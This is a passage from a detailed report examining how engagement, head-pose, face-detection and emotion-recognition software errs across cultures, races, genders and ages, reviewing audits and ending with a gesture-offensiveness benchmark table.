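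$$\text{reported rate} = r \times \left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the true rate, $t$ the threshold, $\mu$ the average size, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\Phi$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With a threshold of 2.5 degrees, the detector catches 96% of group A's nods and 75% of group B's. It reports about 9.6 nods a minute for group A and about 9.0 for group B, even though group B nods more. In the engagement model imagined earlier, which adds 0.05 for each nod per minute, the missed nods would lower group A's score by 0.02 and group B's by 0.15. The drop for group B is as large as the typical difference between two NoXi+J annotators.

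Lowering the threshold to 1.5 degrees restores the right order, with 9.9 nods a minute for group A and 10.9 for group B, but it also lets in noise. Suppose a head is perfectly still, but each reading of its pitch has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The difference between two successive readings then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 degrees. At 25 frames a second there are 1,500 such differences a minute. On average, fewer than one of them exceeds 2.5 degrees, but about 51 exceed 1.5 degrees. A real detector would produce fewer false nods because it can smooth the readings and require a full reversal of direction. The number would still rise steeply as the threshold fell, and smoothing also flattens small, quick nods.

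In this example, a small change in threshold reverses the ranking. That did not happen in the NoXi+J data, probably because the real groups differ less in nod size than groups A and B do, or because Funk and colleagues did not try thresholds low enough to reveal the difference.

A developer can also train a detector on hand-labeled nods instead of using a fixed threshold. *Detection of social signals for recognizing engagement in human-robot interaction* (2017) did this with 19 recorded conversations, in which the median nod lasted 0.74 seconds. The input included the average speed, acceleration and range of the head's pitch over the previous 15 frames, and an LSTM network gave the best results. Such a detector can learn that a slight movement with the right rhythm is a nod, but it may fail on groups that nod differently from the people in its training recordings. The 2017 system also still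 discarded detections that were too short.

### Separate thresholds for six cultures

Another option is to set a different threshold for each culture. Nourivandi, Aathreya and Canavan (2024) did this in *Multimodal Behavior Analysis and Impact of Culture on Affect*, using SEWA, which contains videos of 398 British, Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian and Serbian people. Each participant watched four advertisements meant to elicit disgust, pleasure, confusion and interest, then discussed the last one for three minutes with someone from the same culture.

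The researchers counted a nod, shake or tilt when the head changed direction once within ten frames and its summed movement exceeded a threshold. For each culture and each direction of movement, the threshold was

$$t = \frac{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}{n}$$

where $m_{\max}$ and $m_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest movement in any of that culture's videos and $n$ is the number of videos. The Serbian group had the lowest thresholds and the most gestures, 457, while the British group had the fewest, 160. Nourivandi and colleagues concluded that Serbian participants move their heads more subtly but more often.

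The formula cannot support that conclusion, because it does not measure the size of a typical movement. If researchers recorded 200 videos of a population instead of 100, the range between the extremes would grow by only about a tenth, assuming the values follow a bell curve, but the divisor would double. The threshold would therefore fall by about 45%, and the software would count smaller movements as gestures even though the population had not changed.

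In SEWA itself, the numerator probably distorts the threshold more than sample size does. The six groups average 66 people each, so if they are roughly equal in size, the divisor hardly varies. The numerator, however, depends on the two most extreme readings in all of a culture's videos. One person who turned to talk to somebody else, or one tracking error, could raise the threshold for a whole country. The Serbian threshold may be low only because nobody in that group did anything unusual. A low threshold produces a high count, so "more subtle" and "more often" may both reflect the same low threshold.

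Some of the counts are hard to believe. The software found one nod and 236 head shakes in the German group, and 9 nods and 189 shakes in the Hungarian group. Sixty-six people make 33 pairs, whose discussions would last about 100 minutes in total. By comparison, German novices in NoXi+J nodded about six times a minute. The low thresholds for shakes in every group may partly explain the counts. The software may also have added up movement in a way that misses nods. If downward movement counts as positive and upward as negative, a nod that returns to its starting point adds up to about zero and never reaches the threshold.

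The SEWA analysis also compared how much 49 facial landmarks moved from frame to frame. They moved most in Serbian participants and least in Chinese and Hungarian participants. The researchers suggest that the Serbian group may have talked more, which fits with the lips varying more between cultures than the rest of the face. They rescaled all the landmark data together, which would not correct for how close each person sat to the camera. The same smile moves the landmarks across more pixels when the face fills more of the picture.

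The researchers measured action units with the original OpenFace toolkit. Chinese participants had unusually high values for AU6, which raises the cheeks, and the researchers took this as a sign of intense smiling. But in NoXi+J, Chinese participants had the lowest values of any group for AU12, which raises the lip corners. Both results could be right, because people may smile at an advertisement and keep a straight face while listening to an expert. Or the software may mistake the shape of some people's eyes for raised cheeks, which narrow the eyes. The toolkit's developers tried to prevent such errors by subtracting a person's median appearance over the video from every frame, but this also removes part of the smile of someone who smiles throughout a conversation. Neither study compared the software's action units with human coding for each group, so the cause is unknown.

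The differences affected a model, whether they reflect behaviour or measurement. Nourivandi and colleagues trained a video network to recognise the situation in a clip, such as watching an advertisement or discussing it. One version used OpenFace's action units to choose the most expressive frames. It was right 45.6% of the time on a culture absent from its training data, and 50.7% of the time when trained and tested on different people from the same culture. Choosing frames this way instead of spacing them evenly helped most for the Chinese group, adding 7.4 percentage points in the first test and 11.2 in the second.

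### How wrong are the head angles?

Pitch, the angle that changes in a nod, is usually harder to estimate than the other head angles. OpenFace 2.0's average pitch error was 3.2 degrees on one standard test collection and 3.5 on another, compared with 2.4 and 3.1 for yaw, the angle that changes in a head shake. The OpenFace 3.0 paper reports no head-pose results.

Newer trackers are not always more accurate. *ReVA-HPE* (Vasileiou, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on the same images from BIWI, a set of 24 recordings of 20 people. The earlier systems had average pitch errors of 3.7 to 7.2 degrees. The paper's own system, which compares each image with a reference photograph of the same person, had an average pitch error of 2.9 degrees. On a second collection, FaMoS, it had an error of 6.7 degrees, or 3.4 when the person faced the camera almost directly in the reference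 photograph.

These figures don't show that trackers miss a 2.5-degree nod, because the tests measure the absolute angle of the head and a nod is a change in that angle. A tracker that always reads three degrees too low will still measure a four-degree nod correctly, because the constant error cancels out. A good part of the error seems to be constant in this way. When Vasileiou and colleagues supplied the true angle of the reference photograph, the pitch error on BIWI fell from 2.9 degrees to 1.9. The remaining error includes the jitter that hides small nods, but the published averages don't separate jitter from the rest, so a developer can't tell from them how small a nod the tracker can detect.

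Camera position also affects tracking error. One variant of the system, which calculated the angle of the reference photograph from facial landmarks, had a pitch error of 4.2 degrees on BIWI and 35.1 degrees on FaMoS, where the camera was below the face. A fixed camera also films tall and short people from different angles, so error could differ between groups with different average heights. The BIWI results are averaged over all 20 people, too few to test for differences by skin tone or age.

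### Finding the face

Errors can begin when the software looks for a face, before it measures anything. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested commercial and academic detectors on photographs with added noise and other distortions. The detectors generally made more errors on people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine-presenting, and on dimly lit photographs.

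An earlier study, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), found an error rate of 8.5% for lighter skin (the three lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types) and 9.7% for darker skin (the three darkest). The gap was widest among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, with 35% more errors for darker skin. Darker skin had the higher error rate in every combination of age and gender except feminine-presenting people aged 45 to 64. Dim light made detection worse for both skin groups at every age.

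These error rates come from deliberately damaged pictures, so they apply more to a grainy video call at night than to a well-lit laboratory. A difference of 1.2 percentage points is also small compared with the loss of a quarter of group B's nods in the invented example. For an engagement system that works on clear recordings, missing small movements is probably the more serious problem.

*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) tested four detectors on a different collection and again found consistently lower accuracy for men. Retraining one of them, MTCNN, on images balanced by skin tone cut the gap in detection accuracy between skin tones from 8.44% to 5.60%. The remaining gap may be partly due to face angle and lighting, which also affected accuracy. If the photographs of one group are more often dark or taken from the side, balancing the number of images will not remove the difference.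 OpenFace 2.0 uses an MTCNN detector to find faces, so these findings are directly relevant to the many engagement studies that rely on its features.

Even the measurement of skin tone is uncertain. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two ways of calculating it from a photograph. The usual one, the Individual Typology Angle, combines the lightness and yellowness of the skin's pixels, and the alternative uses lightness and hue. Lighting affects both, because it strongly changes how light or dark skin looks in a photograph. They found that the usual method may overlook disparities that affect darker-skinned people. They also found that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a collection used to train OpenFace 3.0 to recognise emotions, had dark skin. A test on the same collection would therefore include few dark-skinned faces that could reveal a problem.

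### Landmarks, action units and gaze

After software finds a face, it can still misplace the landmarks or misidentify the muscle movements, known as action units. OpenFace 3.0 does much better on both than OpenFace 2.0. On one standard dataset, its average landmark error is 2.87% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, down from 5.20%. Its F1 score for action units, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections, rose from 50 to 60 on one dataset and from 53 to 62 on another. Any model that uses this output will still receive many errors.

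Hu and colleagues say they trained the system on diverse populations, but they report accuracy by the angle of the face, not by skin tone, age or gender. The system's emotion accuracy was 60.2% on faces within 15 degrees of frontal and 58.6% on faces turned by more than 45 degrees, while a leading specialised model fell from 62.7% to 57.4%. Listeners who often look away may therefore be at less of a disadvantage with Hu's system than with one trained only on emotion images.

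The clearest test of OpenFace's action units by group covers only gender. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared OpenFace's readings of AU6 and AU12, the two movements in a broad smile, with expert coders' judgments of 24,600 photographs. Accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women (p = 0.835 for AU6 and 0.715 for AU12). With so many photographs, a large gap would almost certainly have shown up. But the researchers used a program to estimate each person's gender, and it was wrong about one time in eighteen, which would blur a small difference. They also first adjusted OpenFace's cut-offs to fit this collection, which a developer who installs the software may not do. The test covered only two of more than a dozen action units.

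The evidence on action units is thinner for skin colour. Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger (2020), in *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions*, trained their own network to recognise action units and found bias by gender and skin colour, but could not attribute the lower accuracy to those two factors alone. Gaze direction, another common cue for engagement, had received even less attention. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) found no earlier study of bias in software that estimates gaze from images of the face.

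Some errors that look like poor tracking arise later, when the model assigns an emotion to the face. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion recognition models on photographs of children. They did badly on South Asian children and on faces with open mouths, but skin tone did not explain the errors, and White and Black children were not affected. The models mistook neutral, happy and frightened children for surprised ones, so the researchers suspected that the models had learned from adults, whose mouths rarely hang open except in surprise. They then retrained only the last layer of one model on children's faces, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 87%. That layer turns the model's description of a face into an emotion. The description had not changed, so it must already have contained most of the information the model needed.

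### Covered faces

Glasses, masks, hands and headscarves can hide part of the face or its outline. Vasileiou and colleagues found that covering an eighth of the reference photograph raised the average error in their head-angle estimates from 2.5 degrees to 4.5. Blurring the photograph raised the error to 3.2 degrees, and halving its resolution raised it to 2.8. Their test used artificial patches, which may hide more or less of the useful detail than a real headscarf does.

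Mehdizadeh, Barakati and Fraij (2026), in *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring*, built a prototype for lecturers in Kuwait and the United States that finds each student's face and classifies it as interested, disengaged, confused, tired or talking. A version trained only on AffectNet was right 67% of the time on students in Kuwait. After further training on images from about ten hours of local classes, accuracy on those students rose to 87%, while accuracy on general images fell from about 85% to 83%.

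The researchers attribute the initial shortfall to ethnic, cultural and contextual differences in how people express themselves. Those differences may explain part of it, but the two datasets also differ in lighting, camera distance and the meaning of their categories. AffectNet consists of photographs labelled with eight emotions, while the Kuwait recordings show students at their desks and are labelled with classroom states. The 20-point gain therefore doesn't measure the size of a cultural difference.

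The American half of the comparison has a more basic problem, which the researchers acknowledge. Delays in getting approval kept them out of classrooms in the United States, so they used a selection of AffectNet images instead. The published comparison, 85.7% for Kuwait and 83.0% for the "US subset", is therefore between students in a lecture and photographs of people who may never have been in an American classroom.

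On head coverings, Mehdizadeh and colleagues say that partial covering of the face, along with differences in expressiveness, "modestly influenced" the system's sensitivity. They don't report accuracy separately for students with and without a covering, or how many students were in each group. The accuracy figures also come from images of faces already extracted from the video, so if the detector missed a student in a headscarf, the score would not drop. To measure the effect, the researchers would need to mark every student in a sample of frames by hand, then report separately for covered and uncovered students how many faces the detector found and how many the system classified correctly.

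## Do emotion classifiers err more on some races, genders and ages?

The best-known evidence that emotion software rates faces differently by race comes from portraits of basketball players. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of about 400 NBA players through two commercial services, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii and Microsoft's Face API. The players were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes and looked into the camera, so the pictures differed in little besides race and expression.

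Face++ and Microsoft both gave Black players more negative scores than White players. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry, and Microsoft scored them as three times as contemptuous.

### The same smile, different scores

Even accurate software would score Black players as less happy if they smiled less in their portraits. Rhue therefore used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into bands by some trait, here how much they smile, and compares the groups only within each band. A Black player with a half-smile is then compared with White players who also half-smile.

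An article in The Conversation compares how two services scored Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Face++ gave them similar smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but scored Collison as 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's service scored both men as more than 90% happy, but it also gave Collison a small score for contempt and Hayward none.

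The gaps remained after matching, but they differed between the two systems. Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. Microsoft scored them as more contemptuous only when their expression was ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smile widened.

The two patterns suggest different faults. Microsoft's results are consistent with apparent race affecting the score only when the facial movements carried little information. With Face++, something in the pictures of Black players seems to have raised the anger score no matter how clear the smile was.

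In the example, the smile scores used to match players came from Face++ itself. If the software overrated Black players' smiles, the matched players were not smiling equally, and part of the gap would reflect a real difference in expression. The sample also included no women or older people. Both products have changed since 2018, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its emotion scores, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

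### Smiling faces labelled as angry or sad

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, avoided this weakness by judging the smiles themselves. They tested two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, a collection of about 30,000 internet photographs. The test pictures came from FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs that observers had sorted into seven racial groups.

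The FairFace photographs have no emotion labels, so the researchers examined a sample of up to 50 pictures for each combination of perceived race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all. They counted a face as smiling if the lip corners were raised and the lips parted, and as neutral if they saw no facial movement. Then they calculated how many of the faces the models had labelled as showing a negative emotion (anger, sadness, disgust or contempt) were smiling or neutral.

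| Perceived race | Smiling, among faces labelled negative | Neutral, among faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Middle Eastern | no figure published | 51.4% |

For neutral faces, every group differed significantly from the White group. For smiling faces, the differences for Latino and Middle Eastern people were small enough to be due to chance.

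A face cannot be both smiling and neutral, so the two columns can be added. Among the faces that the models labelled negative, about 44% of White faces showed some other expression that might justify the label, compared with about 16% of Black faces and 11% of Indian faces.

However, these shares depend on how often each group smiles in the test photographs as well as on how the models behave. Suppose a model labels 5% of smiling faces and 60% of scowling faces as negative in each of two groups. Group A has 900 smiling and 100 scowling faces, so 45 smiling and 60 scowling faces get a negative label, and 43% of the negative labels are on smiles. Group B has 800 smiling and 200 scowling faces, so the counts are 40 and 120, and the share is 25%.

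Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce equal shares, which is true only if the groups have similar mixes of expressions. A more informative number would be the share of smiling faces in each group that the models labelled negative. The gaps in the table are large and nearly all in the same direction, so differences in smiling may not explain them entirely, but they could explain much of them.

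The discrepancy was also greater for darker skin. In random samples of the training photographs, only 4% of the people had one of the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Khan and Stinson suspect that this shortage contributes to the errors.

### Seven models compared

*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) is a broader audit that tests whether race matters more than gender or age. The researchers merged four collections of internet photographs (AffectNet, RAF-DB, ExpW and Fer2013), trained or adapted seven models on about 405,000 images, and tested them on another 22,858. Most of the pictures come without demographic information, so the researchers used a program called DeepFace to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

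By these guesses, 59% of the people were White, 8% Black and 2% Indian. Men made up 62%, and only about 1% of the people were under 16 or over 54.

The researchers applied four fairness measures to each emotion: equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and treatment equality. Treatment equality compares the ratio of missed to false detections across groups. If a model misses 20 angry women and wrongly labels 10 others as angry, the ratio for women is 2, and by this measure a fair model would have the same ratio for men. For each measure, the researchers took the largest disparity for any emotion, then averaged the four results. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more disparity.

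| Model | Average accuracy | Age | Gender | Race | Overall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 59.2% | 9.8 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 6.5 | 16.6 | 23.8 | 15.6 |
| POSTER | 62.4% | 7.8 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 7.6 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 15.4 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 9.0 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 15.3 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.2 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 14.6 |

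MobileNet, XceptionNet and ResNet are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of an image. ViT is a transformer, which compares every patch with every other. CLIP was trained to match images with captions and is the only vision-language model in the test. POSTER and CEPrompt are specialised for facial expressions. Accuracy evidently does not guarantee fairness, since ViT was more accurate than any of the convolutional networks but had the largest disparity.

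Race had the highest disparity score for every model, but much of the difference comes from treatment equality. That measure is a ratio of two error rates, so it can vary widely when one of them is small, and its race scores ranged from 29 to 62. The other three measures average 13.0 to 17.3 for race and 11.7 to 13.8 for gender. Race still scores highest for all seven models on this average, but for MobileNet the gap shrinks to 13.7 for race against 13.4 for gender. CLIP also replaces ViT as the model with the largest overall disparity.

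The scores also depend on some very small groups. Black faces labelled "fear" make up about 0.1% of the images, or roughly 23 of the 22,858 test images if the test set has the same mix. One more error in this group changes its recognition rate by about four percentage points. Using the worst emotion for each measure favours results that chance has inflated. Five of the seven models have overall scores between 14.6 and 15.6, so their ranking means little.

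The low scores for age don't show that the software works well for children and old people, because nearly all the faces belonged to people between 16 and 53. Such a test can miss problems like the one described earlier, where five models failed on photographs of South Asian children.

DeepFace's race labels add further uncertainty. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a huge collection of internet images, cites an accuracy of only 68% for these labels on the FairFace photographs. Random mistakes mix the groups together and make real gaps look smaller, though mistakes that depend on the expression could make gaps look larger. Hosseini and colleagues used DeepFace for every model, so, as they acknowledge, comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

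### Putting bias into the training data

These audits measure existing models, so they cannot show which feature of the training data caused a disparity. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested this by creating the bias themselves. They distinguished *representational bias*, in which a collection contains too few faces of some group, from *stereotypical bias*, in which each group may have plenty of faces but a skewed mix of emotions.

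An estimated 68% of the people in AffectNet's training images are White, according to the FairFace program. Men and women appear in almost equal numbers, but 56% of the women are labelled happy, compared with 39% of the men, and 13% of the men are labelled angry, compared with 5% of the women.

The researchers first removed these imbalances by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest for each emotion. There were only 680 angry East Asian faces, for example, so they kept 680 angry faces from each racial group. They left out the Indian and Southeast Asian groups because these had too few pictures.

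They then drew new training sets from the balanced one. The sets for the gender experiments all had the same size and the same number of pictures per emotion, so only the mix of people changed. The same was true of the sets for the race experiments, which were much smaller, with about 14,900 pictures each. A dial $f$ controlled the share $p$ of one chosen group, which was women in the gender experiments and White people in the race experiments:

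$$p = \left(\frac{f+1}{2}\right)^{\log_2 k}$$

where $k$ is the number of groups. At $f = 0$ the share is equal, which means a half for two genders and a fifth for five races. At $f = -1$ the chosen group disappears, and at $f = 1$ it is the only one left.

One experiment varied the group's share equally across all emotions, so the group could be underrepresented without being tied to a particular emotion. Another varied its share of the happy faces only, and a third moved its shares of the angry and sad faces in opposite directions. When the third experiment varied race, every angry face at the extreme was White and no sad face was. The researchers trained 198 models of the same ResNet design, covering 11 settings of the group's share, two attributes, three experiments and three repetitions, and tested each on AffectNet's 3,488 test pictures.

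A skewed mix of emotions within a group affected the models more than a shortage of that group's faces did. Across all the experiments, a measure of the skew had a rank correlation of at least 0.53 with each of seven measures of model unfairness, and of 0.70 with demographic parity. The measures of the shortage had correlations below 0.15 in absolute value. In the experiment that varied only the group's overall share of the faces, the correlation between that share and one measure of unequal recognition rates rose to 0.83. The shortage therefore also had an effect, but it was weaker and the skew had hidden it. The skew did more damage when it affected two emotions than when it affected one.

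The biased models were also less accurate. When the researchers removed all the women from the happy faces, the error rate rose by as much as 5%. This suggests that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy, contrary to a common belief, at least when the bias comes from the mix of training pictures.

The experiment may understate the harm of a shortage of faces in the training data. The test set contains few people from the smaller racial groups, so even the models trained on balanced data showed large racial gaps, probably in part by chance. These gaps make any additional effect hard to detect. The researchers also had to leave out the groups with the fewest pictures, which are the groups a shortage should hurt most.

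### Why a skewed mix matters most for ambiguous faces

Simple probability suggests how a skewed mix could produce Microsoft's pattern in the basketball audit. Suppose a model has learned how often each group is happy in the training data and combines this with the evidence in the face:

$$\frac{P(\text{happy})}{P(\text{not happy})} = \frac{\text{share of the group labelled happy}}{\text{share labelled otherwise}} \times L$$

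Here $L$ is how much more often such an expression appears on happy faces than on others. With AffectNet's figures, an ambiguous face ($L = 1$) gets a 56% chance of being happy if it is a woman's and 39% if it is a man's. For a broad smile that is 100 times as common on happy faces, the chances are 99.2% and 98.4%, so the gap falls from 17 points to less than one.

A model that worked this way would treat men and women differently only when their expressions were unclear, as Microsoft's service did with Black and White players. The formula does not fit Face++, whose gap between Black and White players persisted at every level of smiling.

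The mix of labels in AffectNet also doesn't explain why a model would label Black faces as angry more often. Going by FairFace's guesses of race, annotators labelled 8.8% of both the Black and the White people in AffectNet's training images as angry. They labelled 20% of Black people, 19% of White people and 16% of East Asian people as angry, disgusted or sad. Yet the models in Khan and Stinson's audit, one of which was trained on AffectNet, seemed to give East Asian faces more unjustified negative labels than White ones. The companies' own training data may have had a different mix, but the research models' errors must have at least partly another cause.

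### Neutral faces that resemble expressions

One possible cause of such errors is the shape of the face. A person with a low brow or thin lips may look slightly angry at rest, and software trained on measurements of expressions could mistake that shape for an expression. Zebrowitz, Kikuchi and Fellous (2010), in *Facial Resemblance to Emotions*, tested whether this happens more for some groups.

The researchers marked 64 points on each photograph and calculated 18 measurements, such as the roundness of the face, scaled by the distance between the pupils. They trained small neural networks to tell an angry, happy or surprised face from a neutral one, using photographs of 52 White adults who had posed all four expressions. They then ran the networks on 312 neutral faces of White, Korean and Black people. Each network scored a face from 0 to 100, and a high score meant that the neutral face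 had proportions like those of the expression.

| Neutral faces | Anger | Happiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53.4 | 28.1 | 41.2 |
| Korean | 31.4 | 31.5 | 56.4 |
| Black | 34.2 | 51.5 | 78.6 |

Men's neutral faces resembled anger more than women's did, with average anger values of 45.7 and 33.4, but not among Koreans. White men had the highest value, 66.1, compared with 39.4 for Black men. The networks used no information about skin colour and could not have been influenced by racial stereotypes, so the differences must come from the measurements.

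These results are the opposite of the basketball audit's. Software that relied only on facial proportions should have scored the White players as angrier. Facial structure is therefore unlikely to explain the anger scores from Face++, which leaves skin tone, lighting and the companies' training labels as possible causes.

The networks correctly identified only 68% of the angry test faces and their neutral counterparts, compared with 87% for happiness. They were trained only on White faces, and Zebrowitz and colleagues noted that the results might change with Black or Korean training faces. The neutral photographs of each race also came from different sources, including yearbooks and a dating website.

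The finding about gender has more support. *The Expressive Triad*, a later study that applied machine learning to the structure, colour and texture of neutral faces, found that men's faces resembled angry expressions more and women's resembled fearful ones more, in both structure and texture. A classifier trained on such cues could therefore overestimate anger in men even if its training data were perfectly balanced.

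OpenFace can reduce the problem in video by correcting for a person's usual appearance, but a classifier given a single photograph has no baseline for that person.

People also misread emotions differently depending on race. The viewers in *Masking our emotions* wrongly saw anger more often in White actors than in Black ones, whereas other studies have found the reverse. A model that copied its annotators could therefore acquire either bias.

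### General-purpose vision-language models

Many developers now give a picture to a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, and ask what the person feels, rather than training an emotion classifier. These models were trained on enormous collections of internet images and captions.

Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, found that vision language models performed no better than specialised classifiers that use images alone. One reason is that some emotions are rare in the data, so the models tend to mistake them for common ones. Another is that the models can process only a limited number of video frames, and may miss brief expressions that fall between them. The researchers did not compare demographic groups, and newer models have appeared since. But if a model mistakes rare emotions for common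 ones, a group that shows those rare emotions more often would be misclassified more often.

*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) did compare groups, though by the age of the viewer rather than the age of the face. It asked 17 models how pleasant people would find 900 images and compared the answers with ratings from 822 participants. With no mention of age, the models' ratings had a typical correlation of 0.89 with the human average.

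The models did much worse when the researchers asked them to answer as an older adult. Sixteen of the 17 gave lower ratings on average than when they answered as a young adult. Across images, the differences between the models' older-adult and young-adult ratings barely correlated with the differences between older and younger participants' ratings (-0.03 to 0.09). The human ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.60. For 54 sensitive images that people had rated as pleasant, the older-adult prompt lowered the models' ratings by 0.85 points, while older participants rated these images 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Giving the models human ratings of other images helped only a little.

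The experiment suggests that giving emotion software a person's age or culture may not correct for group differences. When given such information, these models generally predicted that old people would find things less pleasant, which was nearly useless for estimating their reaction to a particular picture.

Other evidence concerns judgments of character rather than emotion. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of faces and asked which person was more competent or trustworthy. It picked the face people would expect in 88% of 600 trials for competence and 73% for trustworthiness. When the two faces differed only slightly, its choices on trustworthiness were no better than chance. A model that infers character from the shape of a face might also infer mood, but the experiments did not test this.

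*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a 2026 study of eight image generators, found that prompts with negative emotion words produced more faces that looked older, male and White. The link between negative emotion and men matches AffectNet, while the link with White people again differs from the basketball audit's finding. Developers who use generated faces to fill gaps in a training set could therefore introduce a new skew.

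Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, used CLIP to describe posed faces and trained small classifiers on the descriptions. As they blurred the pictures, accuracy fell gradually on the Western faces and more abruptly on the Japanese ones. But the Japanese collection had only ten people, all women, while the Western one had 70 stage actors, and the two differed in resolution and lighting. The researchers accept that photographic style may explain the difference as much as culture does.

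### Judging an expression without knowing the feeling

None of these face audits had data on what the people in the photographs felt. The basketball audit compared players with similar smiles. Khan and Stinson compared the models' labels with visible movements, while Hosseini and colleagues and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared them with labels that strangers had assigned. Freire-Obregón and colleagues used posed expressions.

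Such comparisons can show that software gives different outputs for similar visible behaviour, which is a serious fault in a program that an employer might use to compare candidates, whatever the candidates feel. But the comparisons can't show which output is right. If a player was annoyed with the photographer and smiled only because he was asked to, a high anger score would be accurate, although the audit would count it as an error. Such cases should largely cancel out over hundreds of players unless one group was in a worse mood, which seems an unlikely reason for a twofold difference in anger scores. Making the scores equal would not make them correct, however, since the software could be equally wrong about everyone.

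Many training photographs also seem to be posed. Khan and Stinson judged that 46.5% of a sample of 381 AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB showed posed expressions, though both collections are supposed to contain everyday ones. They looked for signs such as a smile without raised cheeks, a plain studio background or a recognisable actor. These signs are rough, because people can raise their cheeks on purpose and can feel real happiness in a studio. Still, a model trained on many such pictures partly learns what people do when they want to look happy or angry. Khan and Stinson recommend presenting the technology as a way to detect signals that people send deliberately. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of the field, similarly describes the outputs as predictions of visible behaviour rather than measurements of inner states.

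Lighting, clothes and background in photographs may also vary with race or gender, and the NBA portraits were useful because they held most of these constant. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a more general solution. The researchers edited only the facial features related to race and gender in real photographs, which gave them 480 images covering ten demographic groups and six occupations. They then asked five vision-language models to choose between people, guess their social and economic position, and recommend a salary. Disparities persisted, and their size varied considerably with the task.

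An audit of emotion classifiers could use the same method to test whether changing only a face's apparent race alters its anger score. The editing would have to preserve the expression, and the resemblance study shows why that is difficult. Changing the shape of the lips, eyes or brow can make a neutral face look more or less like an angry one, so the edited face may no longer seem to have the same expression.

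## Can a model read gestures and body movement across cultures?

Software can misread the movements people make with their hands, arms and head in two different ways. Some gestures, which psychologists call *emblems*, work like words. They have fixed meanings that people learn from those around them, and these meanings can differ between countries. *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) gives the example of the thumbs-up, which signals approval in many Western countries but may offend in parts of the Middle East.

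Most movement in a conversation has no such definition. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the other types that Ekman and Friesen distinguished in 1969: *illustrators*, such as pointing, which accompany speech; *regulators*, such as nodding, which manage its flow; and *adaptors*, such as touching one's hair. These are at best loose signs of a person's involvement. People who use more illustrators are usually more enthusiastic, but the strength or even the direction of such a link may differ between groups.

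### Gestures that change meaning with place

Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can identify where a gesture is offensive in *Mind the Gesture*. They used travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies to collect 25 emblems, including the OK sign and crossed fingers, and 181 pairings of a gesture with a country where it is reportedly offensive. Such sources seldom list places where a gesture is harmless, so the researchers also asked two language models to suggest some. They then added the United States and Canada for every gesture, bringing the total to 288 pairings across 85 countries.

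Five people rated whether others might take offence at each pairing. The threshold was low, as a gesture counted as offensive if at least three raters called it rude, offensive or hateful, or if even one called it hateful. The raters came from the same region of the world as the country in each pairing, but not necessarily from the country itself, so some of the "offensive" labels might surprise the people who live there.

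The researchers gave the models two tests. In the first, they named or showed a gesture and named a country. Image generators passed if they refused to draw an offensive gesture, and the other models had to rate how offensive the gesture was there. In the second, the researchers gave only a purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, and counted how often a model suggested or approved the American gesture (here, crossed fingers) where it would offend.

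| Model | Type | Offensive gestures caught | Harmless gestures accepted | Chose the American gesture where it offends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | image generator | 10.7% | 93–99% | 84.1% |
| Imagen 3 | image generator | 47.7% | 70% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-2B | language model | 99% | 1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | vision-language model | 87% | 42% | 82.8% |

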